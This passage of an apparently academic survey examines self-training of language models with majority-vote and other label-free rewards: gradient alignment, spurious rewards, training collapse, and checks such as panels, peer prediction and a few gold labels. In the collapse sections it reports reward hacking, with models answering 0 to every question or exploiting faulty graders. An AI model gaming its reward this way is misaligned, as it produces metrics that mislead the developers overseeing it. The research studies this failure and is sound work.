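They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two gold updates from different questions do not match well, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. So they split the questions into two halves and took three cosines: $X$ between the majority-vote update from one half and the gold update from the other, $Y$ between the two gold updates, and $Z$ between the two majority-vote updates. The ratio

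$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

removes the noise that comes from the choice of questions, and estimates the cosine that an unlimited batch would give. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, it is $0.360 / \sqrt{0.371 \times 0.352}$, or about 1.

| Model | Gold against gold | Majority vote against gold | Noise-corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
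| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although the true value cannot. The Llama estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the smaller model extends down to 0.92, which would be an angle of about 23 degrees.

The errors were consistent with this explanation. The average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. The alignment between majority-vote errors was below 0.001, about the same as for random rewards.

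These comparisons leave out questions on which every response earned the same gold reward, because those questions have no gold gradient to compare with. The omitted questions include those with no correct responses, where majority vote can only reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues put the omitted questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The additional errors would cancel in a large enough batch, but 256 questions were too few.

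### Random flips and a shared rule

Wilson and colleagues ran the clearest test, which changed the pattern of errors but not their number. They started with correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses and flipped some, either at random or by length. The length rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with random flips | Cosine with the length rule |
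|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant $\varepsilon$ disappears and the expected update is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ times the gold update. With 30% of rewards flipped, the model takes steps that are 40% as long in the right direction, plus noise that averages out. The length rule instead wrongly favors short responses on every question. With 31% of rewards wrong, this bias outweighs the correct rewards and the update points slightly backwards.

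Majority vote assigned the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses and had a cosine of 0.997. Rewarding the answer of one randomly chosen response did slightly worse, at 0.961, because it favors common answers on every question. A learned reward model had a cosine of 0.982, although its errors were even more aligned than those of the length rule. The damage therefore depends on the size and direction of the errors as well as their alignment.

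Full training runs only partly confirm that models tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. An update that points the right way on average can still be too noisy for a particular model to learn from.

### Learning from wrong majorities

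If the improvement comes mostly from training on other questions, training should also correct answers to questions that the model never trains on. This fits the results on the hardest MATH-500 problems, where 13 of 66 wrong majorities became correct over 20 training steps. None of these problems was knowingly included in the training set. One turned out to be there word for word and two had close matches, but removing them hardly changed the result. Only 3 of the other 68 problems lost a correct majority over the same 20 steps, fewer than expected from resampling alone.

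He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on problems chosen because the vote was wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each problem in a large training set and kept 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the votes. During training, the winning answer was correct on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after 100 steps. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two contests outside the training set.

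He and colleagues also trained the model on each of six problems separately, with the same log-probability reward as in their other single-problem runs. The response with the highest reward was usually wrong. After all six runs, the model correctly solved two other problems that it had got wrong at first. But it was probably already close to solving them, because they were also the ones that had gone from wrong to right when it was trained on each of them directly. This makes the result weaker evidence than it sounds.

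Cancellation cannot explain the single-problem runs, since there are no other questions for the errors to cancel against. A wrong response must therefore contain something worth reinforcing. Wilson and colleagues' data support this. On questions with a wrong majority, the majority-vote gradients were about as aligned with one another as the gold gradients were (0.009 against 0.007). The differences between the two kinds of gradient had no shared direction, so the gold gradients also had whatever the majority-vote gradients had in common.

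Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish with a readable answer. At the start of the gold-label run, a third of the responses from Qwen3-4B-Base had no final answer that the grading program could extract. By step 8 this share had fallen to 16%. Such responses score zero under either reward, so training on a wrong majority answer still discourages them. Wrong responses can also contain many correct steps.

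Training on wrong labels still leaves a model less accurate than training on clean ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced gold labels with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five math benchmarks ended 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The trained models also became less likely than the untrained model to find a correct answer in several attempts.

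### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer from before training | 27.1 |
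| A wrong majority answer (using only questions where the vote was wrong) | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The model improved almost as much when rewards were assigned by coin flip as when they were based on wrong majority votes, so most of the gain from wrong majorities may have little to do with what the votes contained. In contrast, Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse with random rewards and with wrong labels.

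Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random updates tend to strengthen what the model already does. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its responses before training. It could not run the code, but those responses were right about twice as often as the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its responses. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, whether the model improved depended on chance.

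*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it concludes that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the improvement, and that stronger models benefit more because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong. Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that much of the apparent gain only restored accuracy the model had lost because of an unfamiliar prompt template.

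Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards also improved OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized tests and the Qwen family can't fully explain such gains. They gave two versions of the model, saved at different points in pretraining, the same responses and random rewards. The earlier version never got above 9.5% in 16 runs. The later one started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, although its average gain was only 4.5 points. In another experiment, they replaced every training question with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a math problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without that instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

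These results make every gain from self-training harder to interpret, especially in Qwen models. He and colleagues used a Qwen model for their runs on wrong majorities, as did Wilson and colleagues for all their training runs. Wilson and colleagues trained only with gold labels and majority votes, so we can't tell how many of the 13 repairs random rewards would also have produced. Their gradient measurements are less exposed to this problem because they cover two Llama models and include a random reward, which had a cosine near zero with the gold update at every batch size. But they took those measurements at a point where clipping has no effect, so the comparison misses any improvement that clipping causes during training.

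### Where gold labels stay ahead

Updates from majority-vote reward and from gold labels can agree closely at every step and still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each for 20 steps and tested both versions on all of MATH-500. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote reward and to 0.845 with gold labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by 0.237 and 0.262, respectively. Majority-vote training thus achieved about 90% of the gold-label improvement in single answers but only a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer, as expected if it mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more often.

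Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly help. Majority-vote training still trailed training on gold labels at step 10, so leftover noise within each batch is probably not the cause of this gap. Errors that build up across steps are a more likely cause. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than chance would predict, but more slowly than the gold signal.

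By the rule for adding steps, a shared component with an alignment of 0.03 starts to dominate after about 33 steps, but this run lasted only 26. If the alignment stayed the same, a longer run would drift much further from the gold-label run.

The run was also short enough that hardly any question had to be repeated, since 26 batches of 256 use less than a quarter of the 29,000 training problems. A model is unlikely to learn a wrong label from a question it sees only once. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems, the same questions came up at every step, and wrong answers took over on them even as results elsewhere improved. This difference in repetition largely reconciles the batch account with the theorem about single questions.

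Votes also work better when they come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with the untrained model's votes on the same questions. The untrained model's votes were almost as accurate (33% correct against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's.

### The prediction about misconceptions

Wilson and colleagues conclude that majority vote should fail where errors recur across many questions, as with widely held misconceptions. They did not test this prediction. They took all their measurements on mathematics problems, where one mistake usually has little to do with the next.

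The prediction also assumes that the errors behind different misconceptions are shared across questions, which doesn't follow from their being shared across people. A model may answer that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Both errors are common among people, but their gradients may have nothing in common, in which case they would cancel like errors in arithmetic. They would align if they had a common cause, such as a habit of choosing the most familiar answer, or a discredited medical theory that leads to wrong answers on hundreds of questions.

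The closest evidence from full training runs concerns faulty grading programs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted errors in the program that graded them. Random errors only slowed learning. When the program accepted any answer in a narrow range around the correct one, accuracy stopped improving too early. They then kept only the half of the range above the correct answer, or only the half below it. The program now accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, probably because all the remaining errors pushed them in the same direction. When the program accepted any response that contained the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

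The planted faults in these experiments let models learn a trick that earned the reward on every question, whereas a misconception about medicine earns no reward on a question about history. With the stored gradients that Wilson and colleagues used, one could test this more directly by comparing how closely errors align on unrelated myths and on myths that follow from a single false theory.

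## How models learn to agree for the sake of the reward

Wrong votes do the most damage when they err in the same way on every question. In the extreme case, majority-vote training can produce a model that gives the same answer to every question. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task the reward was meant to measure. A training run has collapsed when the reward stays high or rises while accuracy falls.

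### One answer for every question

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote reward and published two of its responses from step 846. One question was about making a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water, and the model correctly multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams. The other was about a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction that grows with its speed, and the model correctly derived a top speed of $\tau_0/k$. Both responses then gave 0 as the final answer. They earned the full reward of 1.0 because all the other responses to those questions also answered 0.

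Majority-vote reward depends only on whether the final answers to a question match. If a model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, its average reward is about 0.70. A model that answers 0 to everything always matches its own majority, so its average reward is 1, the highest possible. So is the average reward of a model that is always right, or of one that gives each question its own fixed wrong answer. Since all three get the same reward, training can end with whichever behavior is easiest to learn. Shafayat and colleagues argue that we should expect the constant answer when it is easier to learn than solving the problems.

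Training also doesn't push the model to change back, because a question no longer affects the model once all the responses to it earn the same reward.

It is less clear how a constant answer first spreads, but it may start with difficult questions. Suppose the right answer to a hard question has a probability of 0.05, while 0, a common answer to exercises in general, has a probability of 0.08, and no other answer exceeds 0.04. With enough samples, 0 gets the most votes, and training makes it more likely. If this happens on many hard questions, the updates add up because they push the model in the same direction, unlike the unrelated errors that Wilson and colleagues measured. The model could then start answering 0 to easier questions too, because the same parameters produce those answers.

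### Early gains, then a sudden fall

Shafayat and colleagues gave an early description of this kind of collapse in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level math problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 responses per problem. Accuracy on three contests outside the training set at first rose about as fast as it did with gold labels, and it roughly doubled. It peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell steeply, while accuracy in the gold-label run kept improving slowly.

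The average reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote an essentially random string of tokens, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Unlike the model that worked out 68.4 grams, it had also stopped reasoning sensibly. Majority-vote reward counts only the final answer, so it does nothing to preserve the reasoning.

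At 16 problems per step, the peak came before the model had finished its first pass through the data. The collapse must therefore have come from something the model learned across questions, rather than from repeated training on wrong answers to the same questions.

On the easier MATH training set, which has 12,000 problems, the model collapsed only after more than two passes. Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard problems speed up collapse, so they tested training on the easiest third of DAPO. Selecting the problems with the largest majorities, which requires no gold labels, delayed collapse enough that the model was still improving after three passes.

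In another experiment, the model trained on stored answers, chosen by a single round of votes from the original model. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the usual method at its best. This makes sense because a model that always answers 0 then earns a reward only on questions whose stored answer is 0.

### Five rewards and their failures

He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on DAPO. They tuned the settings separately for each reward.

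| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most frequent final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Ever shorter answers |
| Average log-probability | A high probability per token | Repetition |
| Low token entropy | Few plausible options for each token | Repetition |

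The last three failures occur because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by writing shorter responses.

He et al. suggest that averaging over the length would probably remove the incentive to write less. The average log-probability reward already averages over the length, but it creates an incentive to pad. A 100-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has an average log-probability of −0.105. If the model adds 100 tokens of repeated text, which are easy to predict and have a probability of 0.99 each, the average rises to −0.058.

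Majority vote has neither weakness, which may be why it declined more slowly. But it failed in the end too. He and colleagues varied four settings, and almost every combination eventually collapsed:

- **Responses per question.** With 32 responses, majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted for a full pass through the data. More responses make the vote more reliable, but they also made the model converge on its answers sooner.
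- **Sampling temperature.** Less random sampling made the votes unstable early on. More random sampling kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak accuracy.
- **Penalty for leaving the original model.** A small penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.
- **Questions per update.** Each step used 64 questions. Making a separate update for each question led to collapse within 20 steps, while a single update for all 64 was the most stable. He and colleagues blame rewards that are out of date by the time the model learns from them. However, 20 steps of 64 updates make 1,280 updates, so part of the effect may simply be more training.

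Tuning delayed the collapse a lot, but with the best settings combined, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

### Why small training sets stay stable

He and colleagues then trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The middle column is calculated from those numbers.

| Problems in the training set | Times each problem came up | Result |
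|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapsed |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapsed |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapsed |
| 16,384 | 1 | Collapsed |

They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random starting points. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed, and those with 512 always did. This may be surprising, since the repetition in smaller sets gives wrong answers more chances to become entrenched.

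Their hypothesis is local overfitting. A model can learn to agree with itself on 32 problems by memorizing 32 separate answers, which takes small changes that barely affect its answers to other questions. With thousands of problems, there are too many answers to memorize individually, so the model changes its general behavior. One general way to agree with itself is to answer every question alike. They found that the model diverged about twice as far from the original with 512 problems as with 32, which supports the hypothesis.

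Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but they explain it differently. The model soon settles on one answer to each problem, and the reward then no longer changes the model. Training has effectively stopped before the model could find a single answer to give to every problem, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which its answers still differ. A model that has stopped learning also stays close to the original, so the divergence figures fit both explanations. It would help to know whether models trained on 32 problems collapse if new problems replace the old ones as soon as the answers agree.

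The limit between 128 and 512 problems probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. Zuo and colleagues trained a stronger model on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and its performance came close to that of the gold-label run.

Even a stable run can stall with most of the problems unsolved. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the share of responses that gave the majority answer. This share rose much faster with majority-vote reward than with gold labels. Soon after it reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy leveled off. Accuracy ended at 22%, up from 7.5% before training, while a model trained on the same problems with gold labels reached 63%. Some of that difference must be memorization, because the gold-label model was trained on the test answers.

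### What collapse does to other tasks

If the model changes its general behavior, the damage should extend beyond the training questions. Within mathematics, it clearly does. Shafayat and colleagues measured the fall on contests the model had not trained on, and it began at about the same step on each.

The evidence is weaker for subjects other than math. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems and also tested it on programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

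| Test | Before training | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Low entropy | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH-500) | 72.4 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Programming (LiveCode) | 23.4 | 30.5 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 50.9 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 52.9 | 56.9 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 57.1 |

None of the self-generated rewards lowered any of these scores, and majority-vote training on math improved programming as much as gold labels did. But the math scores are well above the starting point, so these models had evidently not collapsed when Zhang and colleagues tested them. The results show that self-training can be harmless to other skills while it is going well, but they don't show how much a collapsed model loses.

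### Too much coherence

Methods that search for coherent answers have a similar weakness. If a model sees many questions in a row with the answer 0, it will predict 0 for the next one too, so a constant set of answers takes few bits to describe. The labeling that marked every claim true in the ICM example had the same advantage, and it scored best on mutual predictability alone.

Qiu and colleagues ran into this kind of problem in preliminary runs of their Gibbs sampler on GSM8K. The answers occasionally collapsed to a narrow set, and results varied widely between runs. They suspect the sampler was finding coherent but inaccurate answers. For the main experiment, they therefore drew new answers from the starting prompt half the time, instead of always using the current one, which made collapse less common.

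In the best of four settings, the average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but this figure is inflated because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If a run's true accuracy stayed at 35.6% and every round were a fresh test on 100 questions, the number in each run, the best of 40 rounds would average about 46% through luck alone. Real rounds share their questions and many of their answers, so luck probably explains less of the ten-point gap than this. Still, the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the sampler lost to over-optimization, and nobody could have picked out the best rounds without gold labels.

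The runs reached their best round at round 19.6 on average, with a standard error of 1.6 over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 rounds. If the best rounds had been spread evenly across the run, the standard deviation would be about 12. Many runs must therefore have peaked early and many others late, so some probably got worse while others were still improving. Qiu and colleagues infer from this average that most of the gains come in the first 20 rounds, and they attribute the leveling off to the limits of learning from a prompt. Average accuracy also rose on held-out problems, so over-optimization did not cancel out the gains.

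### Models that resist

How soon training collapses depends heavily on the model. He et al. tracked the share of majority-vote rewards that matched what gold labels would have given. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share dropped almost to zero by step 200, so nearly every response was wrong but still earned the reward. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a similar-sized model already trained on a larger model's written reasoning, the share stayed above 80% throughout. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed by step 40, and a version fine-tuned on example answers improved for a while before it collapsed too. Greater size did not help, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for much longer than the 4-billion-parameter version.

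Rahman and colleagues found that majority-vote training gave lasting improvements only in a math-specialized Qwen model. Training with self-certainty rewards collapsed in every setting they tried, even for the specialized model on math, where it collapsed after about 200 steps. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues had found self-certainty training stable for any number of responses per question, but accuracy barely improved in those runs.

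To find out what makes a model resistant, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 43,500 math problems, one with long written reasoning and the other with only the final solutions. After reinforcement learning with majority-vote reward, only the first version had improved substantially. Additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gain larger but could not replace the written reasoning.

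They explain this by reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the steps of a response support its final answer. Models with little of it tend to memorize answers quickly and learn nothing that carries over to new problems. This explanation is plausible and fits the stability of the DeepSeek model. But Rahman and colleagues had kept only reasoning that led to correct answers, so their model's resistance came partly from gold labels used at an earlier stage.

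### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Their tuning experiments are good evidence that no ordinary setting prevents it in the model they studied most closely. Their stable runs don't refute the claim of inevitability, because a few hundred steps are too few to rule out later collapse. Their best-tuned run looked healthy for most of its 1,000 steps.

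However, their convergence theorem does not establish the claim. It predicts that each question keeps the answer that won its first vote, so accuracy would end at the level of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers before training. Accuracy can fall almost to zero only if the majority answer changes from right to wrong on many questions, and the theorem assumes that it never changes.

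Newer methods try to stabilize training, with some success. Zhang and colleagues have the model answer each question and a paraphrase of it, and use the majority answer to one as the pseudo-label for the other. In a second version, the votes come from a "teacher", a copy of the model that is updated more slowly. Both versions trained without collapsing. The two versions and a combination of them beat earlier self-generated rewards by an average of 3.3% on math benchmarks, and by 7.5% for a small Llama model.

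Neither version removes the incentive. A model that answers 0 to both the question and the paraphrase still earns the full reward, and a slow teacher will eventually copy a model that always answers 0. Zhang and colleagues say their approach prevents collapse, but the reason they give supports only the weaker claim that trivial solutions become harder to reach. Yang and colleagues instead weaken the updates on questions where the responses contain very few different answers. Together with a more refined vote, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three math benchmarks by about two percentage points, leaving it about 25 points behind training on gold labels.

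The stored votes that Shafayat and colleagues used remove the incentive, because nothing the model learns can change them. But they also can't improve as the model does, which is why the original model's votes did much worse than fresh ones in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

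## What can be checked without labels, and what helps

Without gold labels, a training run that has settled on wrong answers can look exactly like a successful one. A developer can measure how many samples agree, how much reward the model gets and how often its majority answers change (the flip rate). Agreement is complete, the reward is at its maximum and the flip rate is zero whether the model is always right, gives each question its own fixed wrong answer or answers 0 to everything.

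A model that gives the same answer to every question is easy to catch by listing its answers. A sudden collapse can also show up in the reward, which jumped just as accuracy fell in the runs by Shafayat and colleagues. But only accuracy distinguishes a consistently wrong model from a consistently right one, and measuring accuracy requires gold labels.

Confidence doesn't separate them either. In the main comparison by He and colleagues, the model's entropy fell faster with majority-vote reward than with gold labels, but a developer without labels has no gold-label run to compare with. Testing the method on a labeled benchmark helps only if the real task presents the same difficulties. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method can do well on benchmarks, or on their own stress tests, and then fail silently in use.

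A useful check must therefore add information that the votes do not contain. Yang and colleagues argue that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. The remedies differ mainly in how much of that evidence they add.

### More information from the same samples

A vote counts final answers and ignores everything else in the responses. *CoRE* also uses the reasoning and the model's confidence to choose the pseudo-label:

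1. Link two responses if they end in the same answer.
2. Strengthen the link if their reasoning uses similar wording, and if the model gave both responses a high average log-probability per token.
3. Give every response the same weight, then repeatedly move weight towards responses with strong links to other responses that have weight. The answer that ends up with the most weight becomes the pseudo-label.

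Because all responses start with equal weight, the larger group has a head start. If $n$ correct responses compete with $m$ wrong ones that share an answer, the correct group wins only if

$$\frac{\text{link strength among the correct responses}}{\text{link strength among the wrong responses}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

Eight correct responses would need links about 3.3 times as strong to win against 24 wrong ones. With the published settings, similar wording can strengthen a link by a factor of at most 1.8, from 0.55 to 1, so the correct responses also need an advantage in confidence. At the confidence gap measured in the paper, the required ratio falls from 3.3 to just below 1, and the eight responses can win. But this works only if the model is more confident when it is right, because the same adjustment helps a popular misconception when the model is more confident in the misconception.

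Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, training with CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority vote. CoRE did better in 27 combinations, worse in 13 and the same in two. It was most reliable on the harder MATH-500 problems, where it beat majority vote in 13 of 14 comparisons. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it ranged from 7.5 points better than majority vote to 4.6 points worse.

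Lin and colleagues try to stop correct minority answers from disappearing during training. Their method, TTRL-Guard, tracks each question's flip rate. While the majority answer keeps changing, it reduces the reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested question has settled on one answer, it skips some updates. The protection has to come early, because a correct answer can quickly fall below the cutoff. In the earlier example with a wrong answer at 60% and the right one at 30%, the right answer qualifies at first, but one full update lowers it to 15%.

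TTRL-Guard improved average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 2.1 to 5.1 points over ordinary majority-vote training, with the largest gain for a small Llama model. However, the flip rate falls whether the winning answer is right or wrong, so it shows when a consensus is forming but not whether it is correct. A misconception that wins nearly every vote from the start would hardly flip at all. TTRL-Guard slightly reduces the reward on questions that were never contested, but these include the questions that are easy for the model.

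### Other models

A second model adds information if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues use one to detect errors that the first model repeats. They give the second model the question and the first model's answer, train a probe on its activations, and combine that probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions, this raised the detection score from 0.79 to 0.87, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

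They also compared different second models on the errors of Qwen2.5 7B. A probe on that model alone scored 0.825.

| Second model | Probe on the second model alone | Both probes combined | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 100% |

The two small models are equally good on their own, but Llama improves the combined score more, presumably because its errors differ more from Qwen's. This is the clearest evidence in the table for using a model from another family, but the difference is only about 0.01. The large models improve the score mostly because they are better judges. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first model's activations added nothing. A developer who already has the strongest available model cannot gain from adding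 a stronger one, and the probes need gold labels for training anyway.

Liu instead used a panel of four independently trained models, each of which answered a question once. The panel's most common answer determined which of 12 solutions from one of the models, Qwen3-235B, to accept. On AIME 2024, this method was right on 56.7% of questions, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions, a difference of only six questions. No other way of choosing among those solutions could have done better. On GPQA-Diamond, the panel's advantage was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

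Correlations between errors fit this pattern. The average was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between families. Even 0.47 is a lot. Liu gives a formula for the probability that $M$ models all choose the same popular wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the popular wrong answer. The product is the probability that every model is wrong. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, it is 0.8% if their errors are independent and 11.4% if the correlation is 0.47. With that correlation, all four give the popular wrong answer on 0.7% of questions if half of all mistakes fall on that answer, and on 7.5% if 90% do.

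How often a unanimous panel is right therefore depends on the subject. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The panel's overall accuracy on the last two was below 50%, which is surprisingly low for these models, so the test setup may have lowered their scores. Without labels, unanimity looks the same on all three benchmarks. Liu calls the formula parameter-free because nothing in it was fitted to the panel's results, but measuring $a$, $\rho$ and $s$ requires gold labels.

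### Predictions about other people's answers

People who know an unpopular truth often know that it is unpopular. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a voting rule that uses this knowledge. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted on average.

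One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and more famous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes even though it isn't. People know these two percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, and at first they think both possibilities equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, a person who leans towards yes should expect 78% of the others to say yes, and a person who leans towards no should expect 66%.

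| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 60% | 40% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 27% |
| Votes minus prediction | −13 | +13 |

A majority vote would choose "yes", but the rule chooses "no" because it is surprisingly popular, meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted. People who are unsure which case they are in predict a "yes" vote between 60% and 90%, while the actual vote is at one end of that range, so the true answer gets more votes than predicted. In tests with people on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote.

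The rule needs voters with different information. Samples from one language model all draw on the same parameters, so if the model predicted its own votes perfectly, there would be no gap between predicted and actual votes for the rule to use. If it predicts them badly, the gap reflects poor self-prediction and need not point to the truth. A panel of different models suits the rule better, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what is true.

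Peer prediction uses a similar idea to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. People earn more if their report helps predict someone else's report on the same question. The simplest version pays people for matching each other's reports, much like majority-vote reward, and has the same bad equilibrium, where everyone answers 0 because that pays best when everyone else does.

A later version subtracts how often two people's answers match on different questions. The table shows what two people would earn on yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes.

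| How both people answer | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| By an irrelevant feature that half the questions have | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes the reward for a constant answer, but spurious coherence remains a problem because following an irrelevant feature now earns a higher reward than answering honestly. The theory usually assumes that people cannot coordinate on such a feature, but that is hard to believe of copies of the same model. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised a similar objection about human graders and argued for occasionally comparing their reports with trusted answers.

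There is some evidence that peer prediction can work for language models. Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen used it in 2026 to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made less truthful. The model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even when a model with only 135 million parameters calculated the reward. But the researchers had trained that dishonesty into one model, so we can learn little from the result about mistakes that all the models share.

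### A few trusted labels

Even a few gold labels can expose a wrong consensus. If 60 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the error rate is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would produce 60 correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time. The labels must come from the task itself, and people may not be able to supply them.

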